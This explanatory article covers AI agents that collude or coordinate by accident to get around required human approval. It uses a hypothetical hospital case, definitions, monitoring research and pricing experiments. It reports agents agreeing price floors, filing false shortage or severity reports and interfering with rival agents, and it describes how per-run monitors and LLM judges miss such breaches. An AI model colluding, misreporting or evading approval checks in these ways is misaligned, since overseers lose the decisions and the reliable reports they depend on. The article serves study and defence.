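# Collusion and unintended coordination between AI agents that bypass human approval

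## What does it mean for AI agents to get around human approval together?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. The model itself only produces text, but software around it turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a line in the right format, the software can send an email, look up a customer, edit a record or place an order. The software then returns the result to the model as more text, and the process repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

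Organisations often run several agents side by side. A joint action is an outcome that several agents produce together and that none of them could produce, or did produce, alone. Most joint actions are harmless, and they are the reason for using several agents. They become a problem when a person should have decided on the outcome but was never asked.

### Agents, permissions and hand-offs

An agent's permissions determine which tools it may call and which records it may read or change. An office might let one agent read invoices and fill in payment forms, and let another, with access to the bank account, send the money. Neither needs the other's permissions, so a careful administrator will not grant them. In a hand-off, the first agent sends a message, leaves a file in a shared folder or changes a field in a record, and the second takes this as its input. Often the second agent receives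 nothing else, so it may get a form marked "complete" with no information about how it was completed.

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers work on getting each agent to behave well and pay much less attention to what the agents do as a group. It describes systems such as MetaGPT and AgentVerse as working like an assembly line, with a sub-task for each agent. The team also rated a representative system in each of ten areas, from software development to financial trading. These are one team's ratings from 2025. None of the ten systems had security safeguards, four had no support for oversight, and one, a simulated society, had full support for it.

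Required human approval is a rule that an action may take effect only after a specified kind of person has agreed to it, such as "A manager must sign off any payment above 5,000 euros." Software usually enforces such a rule with a gate, which stops the payment tool from acting until it finds the manager's approval on file. Even when the gate works as intended, the rule can fail because the money may leave by a route that has no gate, or because the approval on file may not reflect a manager's actual agreement to the payment.

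### Separation of duties

Rules of this kind come from separation of duties, a practice much older than AI that splits a sensitive task between parties so that no one of them can complete it alone. A common example is a cheque that needs two signatures. A fuller procedure for issuing a cheque has three steps: a clerk prepares a voucher and picks the account to charge, a supervisor approves both, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Stealing through this procedure would take two clerks and a supervisor working together. Banks call the same idea maker–checker, or "four eyes", because one employee enters a transaction and another must confirm it before it goes through. The practice is still standard in government, and GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the 2025 rulebook for US federal agencies, has a separate heading for segregation of duties.

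In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney wrote these office rules into computer security. Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, but businesses worry more about someone falsifying their books. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only through certified programs, each of which takes the data from one consistent state to another. The system keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which data. The list has to respect separation of duties, and the person who certifies a program may not also run it. Every program must log enough for someone to reconstruct what happened. Specialists met for three days that October to respond to the paper, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

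Much of this carries over easily to AI agents. The triple becomes a specific agent, tool and set of records. The log becomes the trace, a time-ordered record of actions and messages. A hospital can split prescribing from dispensing between a doctor agent and a pharmacy agent, just as a bank splits entering from confirming. The requirement that the second clerk be a *different* clerk is harder to apply.

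Accountants have long known that separation of duties fails when the people involved collude. If both clerks and the supervisor are in on the theft, the paperwork looks correct. ICPAK's *Understanding the Entity, Its Accounting Systems and Controls, Its Risks*, a manual from the Kenyan accountants' institute, lists collusion among the inherent limitations of internal controls. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warned in an archived standard that an auditor can do everything properly and still miss a false statement that staff, managers or outsiders conceal by colluding.

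The safeguard is still worth having among people, partly because people have separate interests. A conspiracy among people or firms always contains someone who might do better by leaving it. A thief who needs a supervisor has to find a willing one, share the money and trust them to keep quiet. Competition authorities make use of these separate interests. When truck manufacturers ran a price cartel in Europe, MAN revealed it and received full immunity, which spared the company a fine of about 1.2 billion euros (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*).

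People also have separate judgement, which helps catch mistakes even when everyone is honest. Suppose a clerk makes a bad entry once in a hundred, and a supervisor overlooks one bad entry in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one entry in a thousand gets through wrong. But if the supervisor finds plausible exactly what the clerk does, the review catches nothing and the rate stays at one in a hundred.

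Two AI agents may not have separate interests or separate judgement. Developers can copy an agent, or change it slightly and restart it, at almost no cost, which Idowu and his co-authors treat as a basic obstacle to applying human safeguards to AI agents. Two agents with different names and permissions can run on the same model, and a rule that compares account names will count them as separate parties. The problem also affects AI safety work, where developers often add a checker agent to verify another agent's output before it takes effect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many of the promising methods for making AI safe depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other.

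### Three kinds of joint action

Agents can bypass human approval together without any of them aiming to. In the simplest case, permitted steps combine by accident. For example, a filing agent marks an invoice "checked" because the sums add up, and a payment agent takes "checked" to mean that the manager has signed, so it pays the invoice. Ordinary language is ambiguous enough to allow such misunderstandings. Hu and co-authors give the example of self-driving vehicles that receive the alert "slow down due to road conditions" and each act on it differently. Agents can also interact in unintended ways without using language. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were asking 24 million dollars for a biology textbook. Hammond and co-authors mention this case in their discussion of collusion, but it looks more like an accident, since a seller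 gains nothing from a book at that price.

Tacit collusion means that agents settle on behaviour that benefits them and defeats the purpose of the rules, without exchanging any agreement. An agent benefits in this sense if it scores higher on the goal it pursues, whether or not it enjoys anything. For example, a claims agent and a reviewing agent might both be scored on how many expense claims they close in a day. They could drift into a routine in which the first writes whatever the second lets through and the second stops sending doubtful claims to the manager. The best-known real case involves pricing software, not language models. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. The evidence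 is indirect, as it usually will be in tacit collusion, because investigators have no exchanged agreement to find and must work from the results.

In explicit collusion, agents agree through messages to act together against the rules or the purpose of their task, so there is an agreement to find. For example, a purchasing agent might propose to a budget agent that they record an order as already approved, and the budget agent might accept. Something similar happened in a test in February 2026. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs, the company behind the business simulation Vending-Bench, that the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents in the simulation. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

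All three can be cases of unintended coordination, in which agents' actions fit together in a way their developers and users did not plan. The agents that act together form a coalition, which may be a small part of a larger system.

The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. Hammond and co-authors doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit will hold for agents whose communication can look very different from human speech. They also point out, drawing on information theory, that two decisions can become correlated only if some information links the systems that make them. That link can be a message between the agents, but a common cause is enough. For example, two copies of one model can make matching choices because they had the same training, without exchanging any messages for anyone to read.

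It is still useful to distinguish collusion from unintended coordination, because they need different fixes. An office can prevent the invoice accident by giving "checked" and "approved" separate fields, but that would do little to stop the two agents that agreed to record a false approval.

### Does collusion need intent or secrecy?

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call collusion. The strictest definitions require secrecy and a gain. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), collusion occurs when two or more agents "secretly coordinate" in ways that depart from the designer's intended rules and benefit them at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses almost the same wording but adds that AI systems may collude without explicit malicious intent. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because keeping something secret, in the usual sense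 of the word, seems to require an intention to hide it.

Other researchers have dropped one or both conditions. Hammond and co-authors accept that there is no universal definition and use "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They chose this partly because it is hard to say what intent would mean in a simple trading algorithm, and partly because classic definitions are about rivals, such as competing firms, who cooperate at the customer's expense. Two agents in the same office are not rivals. They may share a goal from the start, and the problem is how they pursue it.

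Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, put the idea into mathematics. Let π stand for one way in which all the agents might behave and π′ for another, and let U(π) be how well a given agent does under π. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if

- every colluder does better: U(π′) > U(π) for each of two or more agents, and
- every victim does worse: U(π′) < U(π) for each of one or more others.

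It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Neither version requires secrecy or intent, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and the team did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the formula still depends on intent through U, because applying it requires knowing what each agent values, and it is not clear that language models have coherent values of that sort. They also point out that when OpenAI's agents coordinated in 2026 and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, no agent ended up worse off and none was obviously better off, so under the formula none of them was a victim or a colluder. Rose's team therefore lets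 an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, a group colludes if its members have communicated and all then take harmful actions. Communication includes passing word through intermediaries or watching what another agent did earlier. The team wanted to require that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication, but dropped this condition because an investigator usually cannot rerun events with a message removed.

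This definition is workable for building detectors, but it falls short for human approval because it sorts single actions into harmful and harmless, and every action in the invoice accident was allowed. *Colosseum* (2026) comes closer to what approval rules need. In its setting, agents each choose part of a shared plan, and the designers have an objective that scores the plan as a whole. Agents collude when they form a coalition and coordinate to steer the system towards outcomes that go against this objective, while still taking part in the common procedure. This definition applies to the combined result, so agents can be colluding even if each part of the plan looks innocent.

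*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a study of AI judges that favour text like their own, gives the loosest definition of collusion, which is an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. By this definition, a checker agent that is lenient toward a familiar style is colluding, even if the agent it checks did nothing wrong.

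The 2026 incident made the argument over the word "collusion" livelier. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the term always depends on whose side one takes. If a monitoring model reports a rogue agent to a human, who shuts it down, then from the rogue agent's side the monitoring model and the human have colluded. A commenter objected that dictionaries define collusion as a secret agreement. The reply was that people called the behavior of OpenAI's agents collusion even though investigators had found the agents only rarely trying to evade detection by humans. The post does grant that secrecy matters in practice, because the most dangerous coordination would have to be secret while humans remain more powerful than AI systems.

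Effect is a better test than intent of whether agents have got around human approval. If a payment goes out that a manager should have seen, the manager has lost the decision, whether the agents planned it, drifted into it or misread a label. Intent is also a poor basis for a safeguard because, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* warns, it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. So agents get around approval together whenever their joint action takes effect without a decision that the rule reserves for a person. "Collusion" is a narrower term that covers only the tacit and explicit kinds, and it requires neither secrecy nor proof of intent.

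The LessWrong post is right that judging coordination by its effect requires a point of view. An approval rule mostly provides one, since it specifies which action needs approval and who must give it. Some doubt remains when every step followed the letter of the rules, because someone still has to say what the rule was for.

### When a person splits the job

A person can also produce a forbidden result by splitting a harmful job into parts that look innocent and giving each part to a different agent. Each agent does something allowed, but together they do something no single agent would have agreed to do. From the outside, this may look just like permitted steps that combine by accident.

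In this case, unlike in accidents or collusion among agents, a person makes the plan and designs its parts to fit together. The agents need not share a goal, exchange messages or know of each other. That person is to blame, and the natural defence is to look at everything one customer asks for, across agents and over time. In the other two cases, an investigation may find only people who gave reasonable instructions.

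Published definitions do not always make this distinction. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* both count "centralized control" as a form of explicit collusion, which would include a single operator directing many fake accounts. Experiments blur the distinction too, because researchers often tell their agents to collude so that they can study it. Rose and colleagues distinguish this instructed collusion from emergent collusion, which arises without an order. The difference matters because detectors they trained on instructed collusion carried over only partly to the emergent kind.

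## How can a doctor agent and a pharmacy agent do together what neither may do alone?

In this hypothetical example, a hospital runs two AI agents. The doctor agent drafts and updates drug orders, and the pharmacy agent checks stock and releases medicines. The pharmacy may dispense a drug order only after a human clinician has signed it.

A clinician signs order 1, for a 5 mg tablet every morning and evening, and the records system marks the order "reviewed". The pharmacy has run out of 5 mg tablets, so the pharmacy agent reports a shortage and asks for another strength. The hospital lets the doctor agent amend reviewed orders for stock reasons, because clinicians were tired of signing again when only the packet changed. The doctor agent writes order 2, for one 10 mg tablet every morning. The system treats this as a new version of order 1 and copies the "reviewed" mark to it. The pharmacy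 agent may dispense any reviewed order, so it dispenses order 2, which nobody has signed.

The patient still gets 10 mg a day, and a clinician might well have agreed to the change. But some drugs wear off within hours, and some patients tolerate two small doses better than one large one, so the clinician should decide whether that matters for this patient.

### The joined trace

Putting the records of the clinician and the two agents in order of time gives four events:

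1. Clinician: sign(order 1). The system marks order 1 "reviewed".
2. Pharmacy agent: report shortage(order 1), with a request for another strength.
3. Doctor agent: amend(order 1 → order 2), reason "stock". The system copies the mark to order 2.
4. Pharmacy agent: dispense(order 2).

The hospital's rule is that sign(*o*) must come before dispense(*o*), where *o* is the same order in both. The trace contains dispense(order 2), but its only signature is sign(order 1), so the trace breaks the rule.

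Each agent nevertheless kept to its own rule:

- The doctor agent may amend *o* if *o* has the mark and the reason is stock. Order 1 had the mark, and the reason was stock.
- The pharmacy agent may dispense *o* if *o* has the mark. Order 2 had it.

At first, only a clinician's signature could put the mark on an order, so the pharmacy agent could check for the mark instead of the signature. Once the doctor agent could amend orders, the mark meant that a clinician had signed either this order or an earlier order it came from. The pharmacy agent's rule became wrong because the hospital had given the doctor agent permission to amend orders.

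Breaking the rule takes both permissions. If the doctor agent could not amend orders, every order with the mark would have a signature, and if the pharmacy agent could not dispense, no patient would receive order 2. The process can also repeat. Order 2 has the mark, so at the next shortage the doctor agent may turn it into order 3, and then order 4. Each order differs a little from the one before, but only order 1 has a signature.

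### Why safe permissions can be unsafe together

An administrator who checks each agent's permissions separately will find nothing wrong here. To find the problem, the administrator has to combine the permissions and work out which situations the agents' steps can lead to, in any order. That is manageable on paper for two agents and four kinds of event, but the number of possible sequences grows very fast as more are added.

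In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this a compositional authorization failure, in which every action passes its own check but the sequence as a whole breaks the overall policy. They wrote a program that searches for the shortest such sequence. In one small model with eleven actions, the number of rule-breaking sequences rose from 1 at three steps to 29,337 at seven. The program still found the shortest one in less than a tenth of a second, so this kind of search may be practical even where listing every rule-breaking sequence is not.

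Their work concerns single agents, but the reasoning also applies to the combined trace of two. In one experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar for a user who had agreed to share only a limited amount of information in total. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent exceeded that limit through steps that were each permissible. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose reduced the failures only to 20 in 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never overshared, so the failure depended on the model as well as the permissions.

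One complete trace is enough to reveal the prescription failure, as it is for the oversharing. Other failures show up only when runs are compared. Suppose a scheduling assistant may consider whether a slot is free but not why another slot is busy. It offers ten o'clock when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and eleven when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine alone, but comparing the two runs reveals that the reason the slot was busy affected the answer. Pandey and his co-authors prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violation of this sort, because each run complies when taken alone and flagging it would be a false alarm.

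They also tried this on nine language models acting as judges. Eight never blocked a step of the leaking pair, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked about as few steps as in a harmless control. When shown both runs together, eight judges flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. A similar failure could happen at the hospital. If the doctor agent may choose substitutes based on stock but not on the patient's insurer, one patient's record cannot reveal a breach, but comparing the records of two patients with the same order and stock but different insurers might.

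### The same four steps as collusion

So far the agents have broken the rule by accident, but they could also break it through tacit collusion. Suppose the hospital scores both agents on how fast they complete orders, and both adjust to their scores, through further training or through notes they keep between tasks. Amending an order takes seconds, while getting a new signature takes hours. The pharmacy agent begins to report a shortage when stock is merely low, and the doctor agent begins to amend orders that it used to send back to a clinician. Neither proposes anything to the other. After six months, amendments have risen from 2% to 30% of orders, although deliveries to the pharmacy have not changed.

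In the explicit version, the pharmacy agent writes to the doctor agent, offering to report a shortage whenever a signature looks likely to be slow if the doctor agent will amend the order. The doctor agent agrees, and some of the reported shortages are now false.

| | Accident | Tacit collusion | Explicit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events for one order | The four above | The same four | The same four |
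| Messages between the agents | Ordinary shortage reports | Ordinary shortage reports | A proposal and an acceptance, then shortage reports |
| Amendments over several months | Follow real shortages | Creep up while deliveries hold steady | May jump soon after the agreement |
| Independent stock count | Confirms the shortages | Often finds some tablets left | Contradicts some reports outright |

The events of a single order are not enough to tell these cases apart. Monthly figures can also mislead, because a genuine supply problem makes amendments more common too. The independent stock count is therefore valuable, and a hospital that relies on the pharmacy agent's figures does not have one.

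A false shortage report also gets past access controls, because reporting stock is the pharmacy agent's job. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests a similar case and distinguishes technical permission (what the software allows) from delegation (the work someone has assigned). Organisations usually set permissions by role and assign work by task, so an agent can often do far more than its task requires. In the experiments, two agents running on the same model shared a system, and each had its own task but could technically interfere with the other's.

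No agent interfered unless interference was on its list of options, even though the tool for it was always available. Interference was most common when it was listed, the reward depended on beating the other agent, and the text spelled out the benefit. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs.

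Kanchi then added two guards that held each agent to its assigned work. In a simulated queue of security incidents, they stopped all interference and cut avoidable missed deadlines from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still get ahead of the other by exaggerating how serious its own incident was, and neither guard detected that. These agents were rivals, unlike the pair in the hospital, but a false severity rating and a false shortage report are the same kind of problem, because both are entries an agent is allowed to make in its own records and both change what another agent does next.

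### The confused deputy

The pharmacy agent's position resembles an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which someone induces a program to use its authority for a party that lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named the problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators let it write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

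In Hardy's account, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the operators and could not keep the two separate. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the operators added a permission meant for the statistics. The pharmacy agent's check on the "reviewed" mark went wrong in much the same way.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy formally. Let *R* be the list of pairs (who, what) that the access rules permit. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and *R* contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, looks it up. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

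A limit on one agent can also be dropped when that agent passes a request to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent pays. The payment service can confirm that a genuine finance agent made the call, but it cannot trace the request back to a stranger's email.

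Much of this writing assumes an attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for example, defines the confused deputy as an agent that someone manipulates through planted content. In the prescription example, nobody plants anything, and the doctor agent makes a kind of request that is part of its job. But the result has the same form, because the pharmacy agent uses its power to dispense on behalf of an agent that cannot approve a prescription.

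Order 2 could pass or fail depending on which of two principles from these papers is applied. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes that authority may only shrink as one agent passes it to another. Order 2 would fail this test because the clinician authorised 5 mg twice a day, and 10 mg once a day is not a smaller version of that. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that the authority at every hand-off be traceable to a human grant. Order 2 might pass this test because its authority can be traced to the clinician who signed order 1 and the administrator who let the doctor agent make amendments, although neither of them agreed to order 2. Tracing authority to some human is therefore too weak a test when a rule names the kind of person who must approve a particular order.

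### Taking a message for an approval

The pharmacy agent acted on a label that another agent's action had put on the order. Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care* (Athni, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department where one agent classifies fractures from X-rays and two others use the result to assign rooms and resources. If the first agent mislabels a scan, the others may treat the label as accurate and act on it. Passing along an approval is riskier than passing along a diagnosis, because the second agent may take the approval as permission to act.

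*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action, and who can make a tool carry it out. An agent that forwards the words "the manager has approved this" is delivering a message, not authorising the action, even if the manager did approve it.

They also define an "authority cut", the smallest number of signers an attacker would have to control to get a false claim approved. It is 1 when one signature is enough and 2 when the rule requires any two of three. The hospital's authority cut should be 1, because an order needs a clinician's signature, but order 2 got through with none. The calculation holds only if every route to the medicine includes a signature check, and the pharmacy agent checked for a mark instead.

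In one of their experiments, Nemotron and Llama were given requests with invalid proof of approval and still asked for the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool blocked all of these attempts because it verified the signatures itself with ordinary code. That code also ties each signature to a particular item and version, so a check like this would have rejected order 2. However, it cannot verify that a properly signed claim is true, and a false claim signed by a compromised signer went through.

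Making the source of a message clearer had mixed effects on the models' choices. In one experiment, evidence that an agent held authenticated, delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim behind it was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the models relied more on the message without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. In a later experiment, verifying the sender's identity made no difference to Claude, which never chose the action on a false claim, or to Llama, which chose it 98.3% of the time. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero, but it also acted much less often on true claims. If a hospital relied on its agents to recognise a real approval, the result would depend heavily on which model it used.

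### Who may prescribe and dispense in Utah

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Utah lets selected companies test exceptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

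The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the AI in the refill pilots may only renew a prescription that a licensed physician has already ordered. A new prescription, or a change in dose or frequency, must come from a licensed physician. Order 2 moved the patient from two tablets a day to one, so an AI in these pilots would not be allowed to issue it. The pilots also exclude controlled substances and limit how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

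In the first phase, a physician reviews each refill before it reaches a pharmacist. A company that meets its benchmarks can move to a second phase with the office's approval, and its AI may then send refills directly to the pharmacist. Every refill still goes out under a physician's name, but the physician may have approved it only "through the protocol" that the AI follows. As in the hospital example, one signature on a protocol then replaces sign(*o*) for every order the protocol covers. This is a big change in what approval involves, but Utah made it deliberately and in a published agreement, while in the hospital it came about through a copied label.

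The pharmacist's job changes less. Pharmacists can refer any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company, which must give them a direct line to a licensed professional. In these pilots, the AI's order goes to a human pharmacist, not to a pharmacy agent. Connected pairs of agents like the one in the example still seem unusual in other industries too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on consultations with companies up to mid-2026, found none that deliberately linked agents across several business functions.

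Patients have made limited use of the Doctronic service so far. They choose from about 190 medicines and pay $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay drawing on reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, gives a total of 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. The company puts agreement with doctors at 97% and reports no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a lower figure for the first five months, when physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. Both percentages come from the company, and in November ten volunteer clinicians were still reviewing its results for the state.

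Many doctors object to the programme. Perrone reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked in March for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, so it may miss cases that need a doctor. They also worry that responsibility for a bad renewal is spread among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. The state says that the physician named on the order remains accountable and that patients keep their legal remedies. But the researchers say Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, which could make those remedies hard to use.

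Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension was up to the office. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on 19 November. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah went beyond refills in October, when it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The pilot covers only mild cases and medicines applied to the skin. A proposed federal law, the Health Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs more widely, but only in states that have authorised it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

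## Why do agents coordinate when nobody told them to?

In the tacit version of the hospital example, the two agents gradually start bypassing the clinician, although nobody asked them to and neither proposed it. This can happen because both agents score better when orders move quickly, they interact many times a day, they may run on the same model, and each reads what the other writes in the records.

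### Shared incentives

An agent has an incentive if its instructions or training favour some results over others. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), describes two ways a model can acquire goals. Developers first train the model to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, so it reproduces patterns that carry those goals. They then train it by trial and error, adjusting the network to make well-scored behaviour more likely. After training ends, the model still acts as if its behaviour were being scored.

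Bengio argues that collaboration follows from this whenever several agents have overlapping goals, because each can do better by communicating with the others. He offers this as a hypothesis, and says that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and don't imply consciousness.

Agents with overlapping goals can still have conflicting ones. Two shops both want high prices, but each also wants to take the other's customers by charging a little less. Their shared incentive explains why they might want an arrangement, but not why the arrangement would last.

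### Repeated contact

Economists have a standard explanation for coordination among sellers who compete repeatedly. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If all of them charge the price a monopolist would choose, they split the monopoly profit Π and each earns Π/*n* per round. A seller who charges a cent less gets every customer and earns almost all of Π in that round. The others then retaliate by permanently cutting their prices to cost, and no seller makes a profit again.

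Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the next round, so that a euro earned then counts as δ euros now, a euro earned the round after as δ², and so on. Keeping the high price is worth

Π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/*n*) / (1 − δ),

and undercutting is worth Π, once. The high price holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

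(Π/*n*) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For collusion to last, the weight on the next round must be at least 1 − 1/3 (about 0.67) with three sellers, and at least 1 − 1/8 (0.875) with eight. More sellers make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share of the profit at the high price and has more to gain by undercutting the others. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors.

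δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round at all. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is then 1/(1 − δ), and the condition says that sellers must expect at least as many rounds as there are sellers. Eight rounds is not a lot for software that changes its prices every hour.

The derivation assumes equal costs, identical products, no limit on how much one seller can supply, prices that everyone sees before the next round, and rivals who never return to the high price after someone undercuts it. It also assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. If they did, each seller would undercut in that round because no later profits would be at risk. Expecting this, each would also undercut in the round before, and so on back to the first. Slow detection also makes the high price harder to sustain. If rivals need two rounds to notice a price cut, the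 seller who made it collects Π twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which raises the minimum δ to about 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight.

The sellers never exchange a message in any of this. But meeting the condition only means that a high price *can* last. A price equal to cost can last too, since no seller gains by charging more than rivals who sell at cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the theory identifies which outcomes are sustainable, but not which one a given learning process will reach. Finding that out requires running the programs.

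### Pricing programs, from Q-learning to language models

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had programs set prices using Q-learning, an older method in which a program estimates by trial and error how much profit each price eventually brings. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not send messages, but they still learned to keep prices above the competitive level, at which each seller does the best it can in a single round given what the others charge. As *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) recounts, the programs answered a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, a milder punishment than a permanent price war. However, they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful that firms would use them.

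Fish and her co-authors replaced Q-learning with language models, which need no extra training to set prices. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention retaliation or reveal that the competitor was software. In 21 runs with each of two wordings, prices rose above the competitive level. One wording stressed profit again, and the other reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, with joint profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. A manager reading the two wordings would probably not have predicted this difference.

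The team also studied why the agents avoided price cuts. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence. This is better evidence than the agents' stated reasons alone, because it shows that changing the text changes the price. A revision from August 2026 reports that the main results also hold with the newer model GPT-5.2.

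Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well the theory of repeated contact predicts what language models do. Their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and received instructions to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. Two agents with a long horizon settled about 22% above the competitive price, while two with a short horizon ended up at roughly the competitive price. Adding more long-horizon sellers mostly weakened the effect:

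| Sellers | Minimum weight on the next round, by the formula | Price above the competitive level, in Keppo and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% |

The rise from two sellers to three does not fit the simple explanation, although three agents took longer to settle than two. The formula is only a rough guide, because in the theory that Keppo and colleagues use, a seller who undercuts does not win every customer. The results for mixed pairs fit better. When an agent with a long horizon faced one with a short horizon, the rise was 10%. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the rise was only 7%, as one would expect if an agent cannot punish a price cut it cannot see.

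### Anthropic's pricing game

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar game with more sellers and described it in August 2026 in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Three to eight agents set prices in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

In one version, the agents had a private channel. In round 1, one agent used it to point out that the wholesale price was 10 for everyone, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate which of them would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors below which none of them would sell. A person reading the channel would have immediately recognised this as explicit collusion.

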